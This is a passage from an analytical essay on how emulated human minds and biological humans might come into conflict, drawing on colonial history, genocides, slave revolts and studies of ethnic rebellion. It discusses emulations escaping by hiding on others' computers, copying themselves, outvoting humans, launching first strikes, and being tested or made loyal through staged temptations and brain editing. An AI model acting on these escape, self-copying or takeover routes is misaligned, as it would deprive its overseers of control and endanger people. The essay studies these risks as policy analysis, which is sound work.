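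Spain found it harder to accept its losses. It tried to reconquer Mexico in 1829, refused to recognize the country's independence until 1836, and bombarded the Chilean port of Valparaíso in 1866. No former colony tried to conquer Spain or Britain. In these cases the settlers wanted the home country to stop governing them, and once it did, they had little reason to cross an ocean to attack it.

They also had no means of doing so. In 1778 the American captain John Paul Jones landed at Whitehaven, the English port where he had begun his career at sea, and tried to burn the ships there, but he did little damage. We can't tell from such cases how settlers would have treated a home country completely at their mercy.

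### No ocean between them

Britain could end the American Revolutionary War by leaving. Its last troops sailed from New York in November 1783, and each government then had its own territory. Emulations and biological humans could not end a conflict this way, because they would share cities, courts and a power grid even after emulations declared independence. To separate completely, emulations would have to acquire their own land and power stations. That would risk a security dilemma, in which each side sees the other's defensive measures as a threat.

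In the slow-and-costly case, living side by side would probably help. An emulation in London could talk to a minister the same afternoon, so misunderstandings would not have months to grow. In the fast-and-cheap case, emulations would again experience long delays, because they would think much faster than the humans they were waiting for. The Atlantic also made it hard for either side to attack the other, but the speed gap would not protect biological humans in that way.

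Emulations would also multiply far faster than settlers. The population of Britain's American colonies doubled about every 25 years, which contemporaries thought remarkable. But unlike most colonists, every emulation would remember life in the home country.

Those memories might matter less than one would hope. Thomas Paine had lived in America for 14 months when he published *Common Sense*, the pamphlet that persuaded many colonists to support independence. José de San Martín moved to Spain as a small boy, spent 27 years there and fought for it against Napoleon. He sailed home and became one of the generals who drove Spain out of South America.

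Biological humans would have one advantage that no metropole had. At first they would choose whom to copy, as Caplan stresses, so they could fill the colony with people devoted to them. But that devotion might not last. Anyone choosing loyal colonists in 1760 would gladly have picked Franklin, who was then one of the empire's most enthusiastic supporters but later helped lead the American Revolution.

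It may also be wrong to compare biological humans to the metropoles, which were usually richer and better armed than their colonies, and far away. If emulations became the stronger side and wanted the land and energy that biological humans were using, biological humans would be more like the indigenous peoples of the colonies.

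## What have stronger groups done to weaker ones?

Settlers took most of the land from the indigenous peoples of California and New Zealand, and killed thousands of them. Such cases don't show how often stronger groups treat weaker ones this way, because few people write histories of neighbors who left each other in peace.

### How often do groups fight?

In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin tried to count the peaceful cases too. They divided the known outbreaks of violence between ethnic groups in Africa from 1960 to 1979 by the number of chances neighboring groups had to fight, counting one per pair each year. There were 20 outbreaks in about 38,000 chances, or roughly 5 in 10,000. At that rate, two neighboring groups have about a 1% chance of fighting in 20 years. Small clashes often go unrecorded, but even if the true number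 was ten times higher, most neighbors were at peace nearly all the time.

Fearon and Laitin described two ways in which groups keep this peace. In the first, most people behave because they fear that a quarrel will spread. If a trader from one group cheats a customer from another, the customer's whole group stops dealing with the trader's whole group, and both groups lose a lot. In the second, the customer's group overlooks the offense and leaves the trader's own group to punish him. This works because people know much more about members of their own group, so they can find the culprit and spare everyone else. The second way also copes better with accidents, which can set off a long feud under the first. *Which groups fight?* makes the related argument that an African ethnic group's customary institutions can help keep it out of communal conflicts.

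Emulations might be unusually good at policing themselves. A biological human robbed by one of a thousand identical copies might not know which one did it, but the copies could search their own records. Fear of a quarrel spreading would do less to restrain fast emulations, because they would rarely deal with biological humans.

Minorities fight governments more often than they fight their neighbors. An older database suggested that 62% of the world's ethnic minorities had rebelled against the state since 1945, but it mostly covered groups that were already politically active or suffered discrimination. Birnir, Laitin and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing the AMAR (All Minorities at Risk) Data*, studied a random 74 of the 911 groups it had left out and weighted the results to represent all of them. This lowered the estimated share that had rebelled to 29%, and the share with a serious rebellion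 from 35% to just under 17%.

If 29% of minorities rebelled over about 60 years, each had roughly a 0.6% chance per year of rebelling for the first time. That is about ten times the African rate for fights between neighbors. Early emulations would be a minority under a government of biological humans, so the higher rate is probably the better starting point. Grievances seem to matter too. Birnir and colleagues scored each group's political grievances from 0 to 3, and with each extra point, the share of groups that had ever rebelled was about 26 percentage points higher. This is only a correlation, and a crushed rebellion also creates grievances.

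Violence is concentrated in ways the averages don't show. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, counted more than 76,000 deaths from one-sided attacks on civilians in 2025, the most since the Rwandan genocide, and most of them were in Sudan. Wiehler and van Baalen report in *Why communal conflict should be viewed as a wartime phenomenon* that 95% of communal conflicts in 2023 were in countries that also had a civil war. The communal fighting may sometimes have started before the civil war. Whichever came first, the usual low rates are a poor guide to a country where order has already broken down.

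### When strength outgrows political power

Emulations could become strong long before anyone gave them a vote. Morelli, Ogliari and Hong (2023), in *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, studied what happens to ethnic groups in that position. In their model, a group rebels if

*c* < (*m* − *p*)*S*

where *c* is what a war would cost it, *m* its chance of winning, *p* its present share of political power and *S* the value of everything in dispute. Suppose emulations have a 60% chance of winning, 10% of political power, and a war would cost them 30 out of a total of 100. They expect to gain 50 by fighting, so they fight. If they already have 40% of political power, they expect to gain only 20 and do better to keep the peace.

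To test this, the three economists estimated the military strength of ethnic groups in Africa and the Middle East from 1992 to 2012. Groups with much more military than political power were about 30% more likely to be in conflict with their government. Small mismatches between the two made no visible difference. The economists don't claim to have proved that the mismatch caused the fighting, and they had to infer military strength from other information about each group.

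The model also implies that when a group has a large share of political power but little force, the government has a reason to take that power away. If biological humans kept half the seats in parliament after emulations gained control of the police and the power grid, emulations might be tempted to attack to take those seats.

### California, 1846 to 1873

The United States took California from Mexico in the late 1840s, just as gold was discovered there. The non-Indian population grew from about 14,000 in 1848 to 380,000 in 1860, doubling roughly every two and a half years. In *An American Genocide*, Madley estimates that the Indian population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873.

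The newcomers wanted gold, farmland and cheap labor. An 1850 state law let them take Indian children as unpaid servants, and barred courts from convicting a white man on an Indian's testimony. Madley estimates, according to Newsweek, that vigilantes, state militiamen and federal soldiers killed between 9,000 and 16,000 Indians, and probably many more. He worked from army records and newspapers, according to North Coast Journal, so he could not count unrecorded killings. The army alone killed at least 1,688 to 3,741, according to an extract from the book in Truthout's *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*. Taxpayers funded much of the violence, and in 1863 the legislature voted to raise another $600,000 to recruit volunteers.

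By these figures, direct killing explains 8% to 13% of the fall in population. Disease, hunger and forced labor probably account for most of the rest, though settlers made all three worse by driving people away from their food.

Some Californians objected to the killing of Indians. In 1860, settlers killed dozens of Wiyot people, mostly women, children and the elderly, on an island in Humboldt Bay. The writer Bret Harte, then a young newspaperman nearby, condemned the massacre in print and soon left town, reportedly after threats. A legislative committee investigating a militia campaign that year refused to call it a war because the victims weren't fighting back, but the state still paid the militia. Federal negotiators had signed 18 treaties in 1851 and 1852 that would have reserved millions of acres for Indians. California's politicians opposed the treaties, and the Senate rejected them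 and kept them secret until 1905.

Recognizing victims as human did not always stop a killer. Newsweek retells an account of four ranchers who killed 30 Yana people in a cave. One of them couldn't bear what his rifle did to the children, so he shot them with a revolver. This fits the view of critics of dehumanization theory, who doubt that recognizing people as human is enough to protect them.

### The Chatham Islands, 1835

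The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometers east of New Zealand, and had followed a religious law against killing for 24 generations. In 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a crowded European ship. Warfare had driven them from Taranaki, and they wanted a new home. Many were weak from the voyage, and the Moriori nursed them back to health.

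The newcomers then began walking across the islands to claim the land, killing as they went. A thousand Moriori men met to decide what to do. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, the younger men pointed out that they outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders answered that the law was a covenant with their gods, and the council decided not to fight. The invaders killed about 300 people, perhaps a fifth or a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863 from killing, imported disease, and what they called *kongenge*, or despair. Only 101 Moriori were left in 1862.

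There is little record of any of the invaders objecting. The Moriori petitioned New Zealand's governor from the 1850s, and a British magistrate proclaimed their release from slavery in 1863. Seven years later, after almost all Ngāti Mutunga had gone back to Taranaki, a court awarded them 97.3% of the land, because British law in New Zealand gave the best claim to whoever had held land in 1840.

The invaders were refugees whose hosts had just saved their lives with a few weeks' nursing. Neither gratitude nor being outnumbered restrained them. An emulation would owe biological humans much more than that and, unlike the invaders, would remember growing up among the people it might attack. But emulations who had lost their own hardware in a war might be just as desperate as the invaders were.

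### New Zealand after the Treaty of Waitangi

In 1840, more than 500 Māori chiefs signed a treaty with Britain that guaranteed them possession of their lands for as long as they wanted to keep them. New Zealand then had perhaps 80,000 Māori and 2,000 Europeans. By 1858 the two populations were about equal, at just under 60,000 each. By 1896 there were around 42,000 Māori and 700,000 others, largely because of immigration and disease.

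The settlers wanted farmland. At first the government bought it from Māori, often for very little. In 1848 its agent paid £2,000 for much of the South Island and promised reserves that later officials mostly failed to set aside. In 1860 the governor sent troops to Taranaki to enforce a purchase that the area's senior chief had forbidden. In 1863 his successor invaded the Waikato, saying that Auckland was in danger. British soldiers did most of the fighting, along with colonial militia and some Māori allies. Perhaps 2,000 Māori died in the wars of the 1860s. The government then confiscated over three million acres, some of it from people who had never fought.

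Some people in high positions objected. William Martin, New Zealand's first chief justice, argued that the Taranaki purchase was unlawful. Duncan Cameron, the general who led the invasion of the Waikato, came to think that the settlers were using his army to get land.

Māori in New Zealand lost more land through the courts than to the army. From 1865, the Native Land Court put communal land in the names of a few people, at first no more than ten per title. Those people could sell it, and many had to, to pay debts from surveys and months spent in town for hearings. By 1892, Māori owned about 11 million of the country's 66 million acres.

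Māori still fared much better than the indigenous peoples of California. Māori had guns and fortifications, and for the first two decades settlers needed their food and permission. They also had a treaty that later generations could invoke in court. Since the 1990s the government has paid over two billion New Zealand dollars in settlements, though this is a small fraction of what the land was worth.

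### What the killings had in common

The political scientist Benjamin Valentino argued in *Final Solutions* (2004) that mass killing is usually a policy that a few leaders choose to reach a goal, such as ending a rebellion or emptying a territory, when other methods seem to have failed. They don't need a hateful population, because a small number of armed men can do the killing as long as most people stay passive. The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005), put more weight on rival claims to the same land. In his account, the danger is greatest when both groups have a plausible claim and either the weaker one expects outside help or the stronger one thinks it can win easily. He also found that few killers plan mass killing from the start. They try bargaining or expulsion first and become more extreme as each attempt fails.

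Four conditions recur in this work and in the three cases:

- *Coveted land.* Settlers or invaders wanted ground that other people were living on. In California and on the Chathams they also forced some of those people to work for them, but that didn't stop them from killing others.
- *War.* Californian militias could describe a massacre as a campaign, and the Waikato war gave the government an excuse for confiscation.
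- *Weak law on the frontier.* Federal officials in California were too few to stop settlers even when they wanted to, and there was no outside authority on the Chathams at all.
- *Leaders who see a threat.* California's first governor told the legislature in 1851 to expect a war of extermination, as if nobody could prevent it.

Mann also noticed that settlers who governed themselves tended to treat indigenous people worse than distant imperial officials did, since the officials had less to gain from the land. This is hard to test, because officials were also often too far away to know what was happening.

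Both scholars mainly studied places where mass killing took place, but the same conditions have often existed without leading to it. A huge advantage in power doesn't have to end in conquest either. Perhaps a hundred people live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, armed with bows and spears, and they have killed several visitors, including an American missionary in 2018. India could easily occupy the island, but it forbids anyone to go near and has mostly left the islanders alone since the 1990s. India has little use for the island, and its coast guard can keep Indian citizens away.

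Biological humans in the fast-and-cheap case would hope to be left alone, as the people of North Sentinel mostly are. Whether they were would depend partly on how much emulations wanted the places where biological humans lived. Computers don't need good soil, but they need electricity and cooling, which can require water, and people tend to live near water. It would also depend on whether emulated governments could control their own citizens, since one badly governed lineage could do great harm within hours, before any court could intervene.

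In the slow-and-costly case, emulations would be the vulnerable group. Somebody might want their chips, but a desire for land, the most consistent motive in these historical cases, would hardly apply because emulations would occupy only a few buildings.

### Two ways out of slavery

Emulations may begin as property, so it matters how enslaved people have become free. In 1791 the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had about 500,000 enslaved people, roughly 30,000 whites, and a similar number of free people of color. The free people of color, some of whom owned slaves, were demanding equal rights. The French Revolution had divided the whites, who were fighting each other and the free people of color. That August, enslaved people in the north revolted and burned hundreds of plantations.

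The worst massacres came later. By 1793 France was at war with Spain and Britain and needed soldiers, so its officials in Saint-Domingue declared the slaves there free, and the government in Paris extended this to all French colonies in 1794. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave, joined the French side and came to run the colony. He invited white planters back and made former slaves keep working on the plantations for a share of the crop. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to retake control, and news arrived that the French were restoring slavery in Guadeloupe. The war that followed was far more brutal, and the French commander proposed killing most of the adult population of the mountains. After the French surrendered, Haiti's new ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the remaining French whites, and between 3,000 and 5,000 people died in early 1804.

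Even then, the killers considered loyalty as well as color. They spared Polish soldiers who had deserted from Napoleon's army, along with some doctors and other useful people. The 1805 constitution called all Haitians black, including the Poles. A biological human who had helped emulations escape might hope for similar treatment, though most of the people killed in 1804 had never had a chance to prove their loyalty.

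Britain freed about 800,000 enslaved people by an act of Parliament that took effect in 1834. The act made most of them work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" for several more years, but protests ended that system in 1838. The government paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of its yearly budget, and did not compensate the people they had enslaved.

Britain's abolition of slavery involved some violence. A strike by enslaved Jamaicans after Christmas 1831 became an uprising of perhaps 60,000 people. They killed about 14 whites, and the authorities killed more than 500 of them in return. Many in Parliament concluded that if they didn't abolish slavery, it would end in a revolution like Haiti's.

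The balance of authority is a better explanation than numbers for why Saint-Domingue was so much bloodier, because enslaved people outnumbered whites by more than ten to one in both colonies. British planters hated abolition, but they depended on an army that took its orders from London. Most British voters owned no slaves, and more than a million people signed petitions for abolition in 1833. In Saint-Domingue, authority had collapsed, and rival factions armed enslaved people to fight for them. France also revoked freedom it had granted, which Britain never did.

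An emulation's prospects might therefore depend on a government that could overrule the owners, and on voters with no money in the business. If the government paid owners for every emulation freed, they would make more copies before the deadline, so the government would have to set the number it would pay for in advance and in secret.

### Four courses a conflict could take

| Course | Closest precedent | Early signs |
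|---|---|---|
| Revolt against subordination | Saint-Domingue from 1791 | Emulations refuse work or escape; owners tighten control; a government withdraws rights it has granted |
| First strike from fear | Rwanda, 1994 | Leaders call the whole other group enemy agents, draw up lists, and threaten moderates on their own side |
| Lawful dispossession | New Zealand after 1840 | One group's property goes on legal fees and debts; new rules make shared property easier to sell |
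| Peaceful separation | Czechoslovakia, 1993 | Leaders negotiate over assets and citizenship, and neither side claims what the other needs to live |

Rebels need somewhere to hide. In Jamaica, communities of escaped slaves called Maroons held out in the mountains for decades, until the British signed treaties with them in 1739 and 1740. If emulations were cheap to run, escaped ones could hide on computers whose owners didn't know or care what was running on them, and one emulation could become a thousand there. Their speed would also help them organize before the people who owned the emulations noticed.

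Unlike the planters, the owners could delete a rebel and restart it from a backup made before it became discontented. But the restored copy would have the same character and face the same conditions, so it might well rebel again. In the slow-and-costly case, an emulation that needs 20,000 linked chips has nowhere to escape to. It could still refuse to work, as the Jamaicans did at first, and if its skills were rare, that might be enough.

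*First strike.* According to the theory of preventive war, a group may attack a rival because it fears the rival will become stronger. In Rwanda, leaders turned that fear against civilians. A mostly Tutsi rebel army had invaded in 1990, and a 1993 peace agreement promised it half the officers' posts and 40% of the troops in a combined army. Hutu extremists who stood to lose power told people that all Tutsi were the rebels' accomplices. After someone shot down the president's plane in April 1994, the extremists organized the killing of at least 500,000 Tutsi, and of their own Hutu opponents, in about 100 days. The political scientist Scott Straus later interviewed over 200 convicted killers, who talked more about fear of the rebels and pressure from other Hutu than about long-standing hatred.

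The Rwandan killers identified many victims at roadblocks by checking identity cards, which recorded ethnicity. Attackers could use a register of where every emulation ran in the same way. Straus estimated that around 200,000 people took part in the killing. Shutting down a data center would take only a few people, so it would matter much less if many others refused. Emulations with backups abroad could survive such an attack if someone was willing to run them. Biological humans would have no backups, and an emulated attacker could do 100 subjective days of planning in 2.4 hours, although its robots and supplies would move no faster than they do now.

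Copying and speed would make lawful dispossession much quicker than it was in New Zealand. Settlers there needed 18 years of immigration to equal the Māori population. A million emulations, doubling in number every month, would outnumber eight billion biological humans after 13 months, and if each had a vote, they could then rewrite the land laws. Māori lost five-sixths of their land in 52 years. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 52 years in 19 days, and a biological landowner might not find a lawyer in that time. Owning the power stations would give biological humans something to bargain with at first, but they could sell the stations one at a time, each for a fair price, until they owned nothing that emulations needed.

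An emulation could lose everything in the same orderly way, even if no one broke a law or wished it harm. If the rent on its hardware rose a little faster than its wage, it would have to spend its savings, then sell its backups, and finally sell the right to copy it.

Groups separate peacefully more often than the history of wars suggests. *Ethnic politics and armed conflict* (2013) notes that war was rare even while new nation-states were forming, and gives the Baltic states as a peaceful example, though Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius in January 1991. The Czechs and Slovaks separated without any deaths. They had few rival claims to territory, neither side had much to fear from the other, and their leaders divided most of the federal property two to one, roughly in line with population.

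Emulations would find it hard to leave while they shared a power grid with biological humans. Dividing property by population would fail if emulations could double their numbers before the count. Copying would, however, make separation easier for some families. When a country splits, some families have to choose which side of the border to live on, but an emulation with a biological husband could leave a copy with him and go.

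## What measures could keep the two groups on good terms?

An emulation could leave a copy of itself with its biological husband and move away, but most emulations would still share cities and a power grid with biological humans. Proposals for keeping the peace include choosing the right people to scan and altering emulations so that they stay loyal. Nobody has tried any of these on an emulation, and some undermine others.

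### Choosing the first people

Choosing the first person to scan would be like deciding "what sort of god we would like to have", according to Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*. They propose three stages:

1. Volunteers aged 21 to 65 apply from anywhere in the world. The researchers turn down people with brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violence, and also their own staff and relatives.
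2. The remaining applicants take personality tests, which the researchers make long and tedious so that people with only a mild interest give up.
3. A smaller group lives with the researchers for as long as the project can afford. The researchers watch how the candidates treat one another, and anyone can still withdraw.

Feygin and colleagues want to emulate compassionate people who dislike conflict and care little about power. They also prefer people who care less about tradition, because such people tend to report higher well-being. This could be a mistake for loyalty, since religion and family customs are among the things an emulation would still share with biological humans. Picking generous people might not help much. In the 20-country experiment by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, generous people favored their own group more than selfish people did.

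Living together would reveal more than a questionnaire, but the candidates would know that the prize was a kind of immortality, and most people can behave well for a few months to get that. Even careful screening is a poor guide to how someone will behave in the distant future. In 2007 police arrested an astronaut who had attacked a romantic rival with pepper spray at an airport, 11 years after she passed NASA's demanding selection process. NASA has chosen several hundred astronauts and such incidents are very rare, so its screening seems to work fairly well. Similar screening may not work as well for emulation, because candidates would have the chance to become a million people, which no astronaut had.

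Power might also change someone who was sincerely kind when tested. *3. Uploading* warns against assuming that emulations are safe because they have human values, which Stalin also had. Someone with human values wants what people want, but may not feel love, the less common desire for other people to have it too.

### What tests on copies could show

Researchers could learn much more after the scan by starting copies from a saved state and putting them through staged temptations, as Shulman proposed. Suppose they try 1,000 variations of a scene in which a copy could safely steal from biological humans, and no copy steals. If the true rate of stealing is *f*, the chance of seeing no theft in *n* trials is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *f* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so after 1,000 trials without a theft, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. If a million copies later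 faced the same temptation, 3,000 might give in.

Researchers could also test how character changes with age by running a copy at high speed. At 1,000 times human speed, a copy lives through 50 subjective years in 18 days. At five times human speed, the same test takes ten years and, at $40,000 an hour, costs $3.5 billion, so nobody could do this for the first costly emulations. Even when the test is cheap, the copy would need a realistic society to grow old in, and it is hard to reproduce a society of a billion emulations without actually creating one.

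*The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a reply to a book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone, is more optimistic. Its scenario has billions of copies of one sensible, benevolent person running at 100 times human speed. To keep their values from drifting, they would switch off each copy after 20 subjective years, or 73 calendar days. Most copies would be less than a subjective year old, and a younger copy would watch each older one.

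Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that identical minds share blind spots, so a billion of them could make the same well-meant mistake. Another thought that a huge society of copies would develop strange ideas, as AI chatbots do when they talk to each other for a long time. That comparison seems weak, since human villages have talked among themselves for centuries and stayed recognizably human. The most serious objection is that a rival who let copies run longer would get more experienced workers and might win, so the precautions would last only if everyone adopted them.

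### Scanning many people early

Eckersley and Sandberg suggested that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them might be safer, because there would then be more emulations at the start. They called this prediction weaker than their others and more dependent on the scenario. Their reasoning is presumably that laboratories could store thousands of scans while waiting for a good enough model of the neuron, then start thousands of different people once they have it. But if scanning is the last step to work, the first person scanned may be the only one emulated for a while.

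A larger first population would also give more families members in both groups. If each scanned person has a circle of 52 people, as the students in Roberts and Dunbar's study did, and the scanned people are spread evenly among eight billion biological humans, the chance that a given biological human is close to at least one of them is roughly 1 − *e*<sup>−52*N* ÷ 8 billion</sup>, where *N* is the number of people scanned.

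| People scanned | Biological humans close to at least one of them |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0002% |
| 1 million | 0.6% |
| 10 million | 6% |
| 100 million | 48% |

Real volunteers would cluster in certain cities and families, so the true figures would be lower. Family ties would reach much of the world only after tens of millions of scans, though a single country could achieve similar coverage with far fewer.

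The main obstacle to emulating a variety of people is cost. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that making many emulations of one person takes only one scan, and engineers have to optimize the program only once. If a scan costs $10 million and each copy costs $10,000, a firm that wants 1,000 workers can pay about $20 million for copies of one person or about $10 billion to scan a thousand people. The price of a scan might also fall more slowly than the price of computing, because each new person means another brain to slice and image. Governments that wanted variety would probably have to pay for it or require it.

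If scanning destroys the brain, most healthy people will refuse, so many early volunteers would be dying. Feygin and colleagues' age limit of 65 would exclude most of these dying volunteers. That might be a pity, because a dying grandmother gives up little by being scanned and may have a dozen descendants who want her treated well.

Scanning widely also means screening less carefully. If the selectors miss one dangerous person per 1,000 people scanned, a million scans will include about 1,000 such people, while a group of 300 will probably include none. But if the group of 300 includes one, that person's lineage might make up one in 300 emulations, or much more if it copies itself faster than the others. A population drawn from a million scans would at least contain many people with reasons to oppose any one lineage.

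In the slow-and-costly case, laboratories could store far more scans than they could afford to run. The families of people in storage would have strong reasons to want cheaper hardware and laws that protected emulations.

### Copies at the polls

A city has 100,000 voters, of whom 52% support one party and 48% the other. A supporter of the losing party who could make just over 4,000 copies of herself on election morning would change the result. If each copy costs $4 an hour and the polls are open for 13 hours, the copies would cost about $210,000, less than many campaigns spend on advertising. At $40,000 an hour each, they would cost about $2 billion, so the problem arises almost entirely in the fast-and-cheap case. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must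 either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate who can create minds.

*3. Uploading* would change the rule by counting the biological people whom emulations came from. All the copies of one person would share a single vote, and if that person was still alive in the original body, they would have to share it too. The 4,000 copies would then add nothing to the count. This is simple and hard to cheat, but it creates several problems:

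- A biological woman with nine copies would have a tenth of a vote. A thief who made 990 more could cut her share to a thousandth.
- Two copies who had lived apart for a century might agree on nothing, yet they would still have to divide one vote.
- If all emulations came from 300 people, they would have 300 votes between them, about as many as a village, even if they numbered billions and ran the economy.

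Leaving emulations with almost no votes could be dangerous. In the model by Morelli and colleagues, such emulations would rebel if they had a 60% chance of winning a war, unless their losses from fighting would be worth at least 60% of everything in dispute. Scanning a varied population would make the voting rule easier to accept, since ten million scanned people would have ten million votes.

The same proposal also divides each person's human rights and moral worth among the copies, which goes much too far. If a thousand copies share one person's moral worth, torturing one copy counts a thousandth as much as torturing a biological human. But Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same mind twice produces twice as much conscious experience. A country could make copies share one vote and still give every copy full protection from torture.

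Regulating the copying of emulations would not require changing ordinary voting rules. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies mass-produced illegally, to remove the incentive to make them. This limit would be hard on the copies, who broke no law. Enforcing it would also mean inspecting any computer that could run an emulation, including privately owned ones. Many emulations might still support it, because every new copy competes with them for work.

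Votes would help fast emulations less than one might expect, whatever the voting rule. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 4,000 years between elections held every four years. It would probably care much more about courts that could hear an urgent complaint within a second or two of calendar time.

### The case for full legal rights, and the case against

People who expected to become slaves would mostly refuse to be scanned, except to escape death, and *3. Uploading* predicts that they would campaign for the rights of emulations while still alive. The essay concludes that a society must either prevent uploading or give emulations rights as close to human rights as it can. Bostrom and Shulman propose the more general principle that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They intend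 it mainly to keep digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste.

Legal personhood would remove the most obvious motive for revolt, and Salib and Goldstein's models suggest that property and contracts would give both sides something to lose. But personhood is a bundle of rights, and they carry different risks:

| Right | Grievance it removes | Risk for biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from torture, deletion and forced copying | Living at an owner's mercy | Police may be slower to stop a dangerous emulation |
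| Wages, property and contracts | Unpaid work | Emulations may come to own most land and power stations |
| Voting | Having no say in the law | Copies may outvote everyone else |
| Welfare payments | Eviction when work runs out | The cost may grow without limit |
| Unlimited copying | Control by others over who may exist | All the other risks grow much faster |

Welfare payments show how important the last row is. If a government promised every emulation $1,000 a month, and an initial population of 1,000 doubled every month, the government would owe about $1 trillion a month after 20 months. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call such claims "effectively insatiable".

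The strongest argument against full rights for emulations is that even kind emulations with ordinary values might decide that biological humans use too much energy. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, so one biological life uses as much energy as 120 digital ones. A parliament of emulations that valued every life equally might feel obliged to use the energy to support the 120 digital minds instead.

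People with ordinary human values have made smaller decisions of this kind. Newfoundland's provincial government offers households in remote fishing villages at least $250,000 each to move if most residents agree, because supplying the villages with ferries and electricity is so expensive. At the end of 2019 it ended these services to Little Bay Islands, whose residents had voted unanimously to leave. One couple stayed and lived off the grid. Emulations might offer biological humans a generous payment and a free scan, then stop maintaining the water supply for those who refused. Unlike the villagers, who could move to another town and live much as before, biological humans would have to give up their bodies to accept the offer.

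However, the same government spent a large sum on each household and waited for their consent, which an enemy would be unlikely to do. People also spend a great deal on elderly parents without asking whether the money could help more strangers. If emulations became rich enough, they could keep every biological human comfortable for a tiny fraction of their income, and they might rarely consider whether that spending was efficient. Efficiency would matter most if energy or land became scarce.

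In the slow-and-costly case, one emulation uses as much electricity as more than 10,000 American homes, so anyone reasoning strictly about efficiency would instead pause the emulation.

### Making emulations loyal by altering them

A reader of *3. Uploading* suggested the more direct method of editing, monitoring and controlling an emulated brain until it was trustworthy, since researchers could read and change every part of it. He admitted that this was "pretty dystopian" but would accept it if humanity's survival depended on it.

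*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes what making an emulation loyal might involve. In its example, a fictional company builds an emulation named Emma by averaging brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company lets her think she has escaped and watches what she does. When she chooses wrongly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It also makes her feel fear or stress whenever she has a disloyal thought, until the thoughts stop. One stage of this process takes about 10 million subjective years.

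Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in Emma's treatment. Five of them bear most directly on engineered loyalty:

| Wrong | How the company commits it | Possible remedy | Why the remedy falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | It deletes copies that fail | Keep backups | Somebody may delete the backups later |
| Suffering | It uses fear, and stages betrayals and bereavements | Switch off her capacity for pain | She may no longer function properly |
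| Deception | It stages escapes and hides her real situation | Ask for her consent | She can't give informed consent to something she must not know about |
| Brainwashing | It removes beliefs it dislikes | Give her values that she endorses | She gets no fair chance to question them |
| Disenfranchisement | It gives her no vote and no political opinions | Appoint someone at the company to defend her interests | She still has no say in the laws that govern her |

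They also argue that pleasure can't make up for all this, since treating one copy well doesn't repair a wrong to another. In their view, even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like ours would oblige the company to justify what it does, though they don't claim that ethical methods are impossible.

Emma is a composite with no childhood or family. Someone who copied a specific person could skip the long training, because a faithful emulation would think coherently from the start. The person copied could also consent before the scan, which Emma could not. But it is doubtful that such consent would bind the emulation. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation must honor a contract that only the original signed. The person might also have agreed to far more than they could imagine. And an emulated man who remembers loving his country or his God would lose something he already had if an engineer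 removed that love.

Altering emulations to make them loyal could also backfire, because an emulation that discovered the change would have good reason to hate its makers. Even an unaltered emulation would know that earlier copies had been tested with staged escapes and false offers, so it might mistake a real treaty proposal from biological humans for another test. This doubt could make a disloyal emulation behave, but it would also stop an honest one from trusting a sincere promise.

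Bradley and Saad's most drastic suggestion is a worldwide halt to developing more advanced emulations and AI systems until someone can make them both safe and well treated. They admit that this may be unrealistic and also suggest narrower measures:

- *Targeted bans* on systems that show signs of consciousness, or that would be dangerous if disloyal. A ban based on consciousness would rule out almost every human emulation.
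- *Research* into which systems have interests that matter morally.
- *A tax* that rises both with the signs that a system has moral status and with how badly its owner treats it. A faithful emulation would show nearly all the signs, so its owner could lower the tax only by treating it better.
- *Legal protection*, which could also discourage companies from creating such minds.

### Restrictions without a lower class

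Limits on copying or speed would protect biological humans, but a separate set of laws for emulations would also remind them daily that they were a separate group. It would deny them the equal status that Allport thought useful contact needed and go against Hanson's advice to let everyone live under shared institutions. *3. Uploading* proposes that emulations who copy themselves or run fast should accept conditions such as less mental privacy or close supervision by a trustworthy AI system. Somebody would have to build that system first. One reader thought it would be enough to power down the troublemakers, but the essay's author had already argued that a technically advanced society can't risk having even a few skilled people angry enough to sabotage it.

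A government could reduce the conflict by restricting certain activities rather than restricting emulations as a group. It could bar anyone running faster than human speed from trading shares or sitting in parliament, and let any emulation that slowed down do both. If copies had to share a vote, an emulation that had never copied itself would keep a full vote. Fast emulations and large lineages might still feel like a lower class, but individuals could leave it, which by Tajfel and Turner's reasoning would make them less likely to fight as a group.

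Some restrictions would still apply to emulations who had done nothing wrong, especially at first. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe compensation to AI systems it restricts for public safety, and that it could save their states and pay them once the danger has passed. An early emulation might accept ten years of close supervision on those terms. It would have more reason to believe the promise if the money was already in a trust and someone other than its supervisors held its backup.
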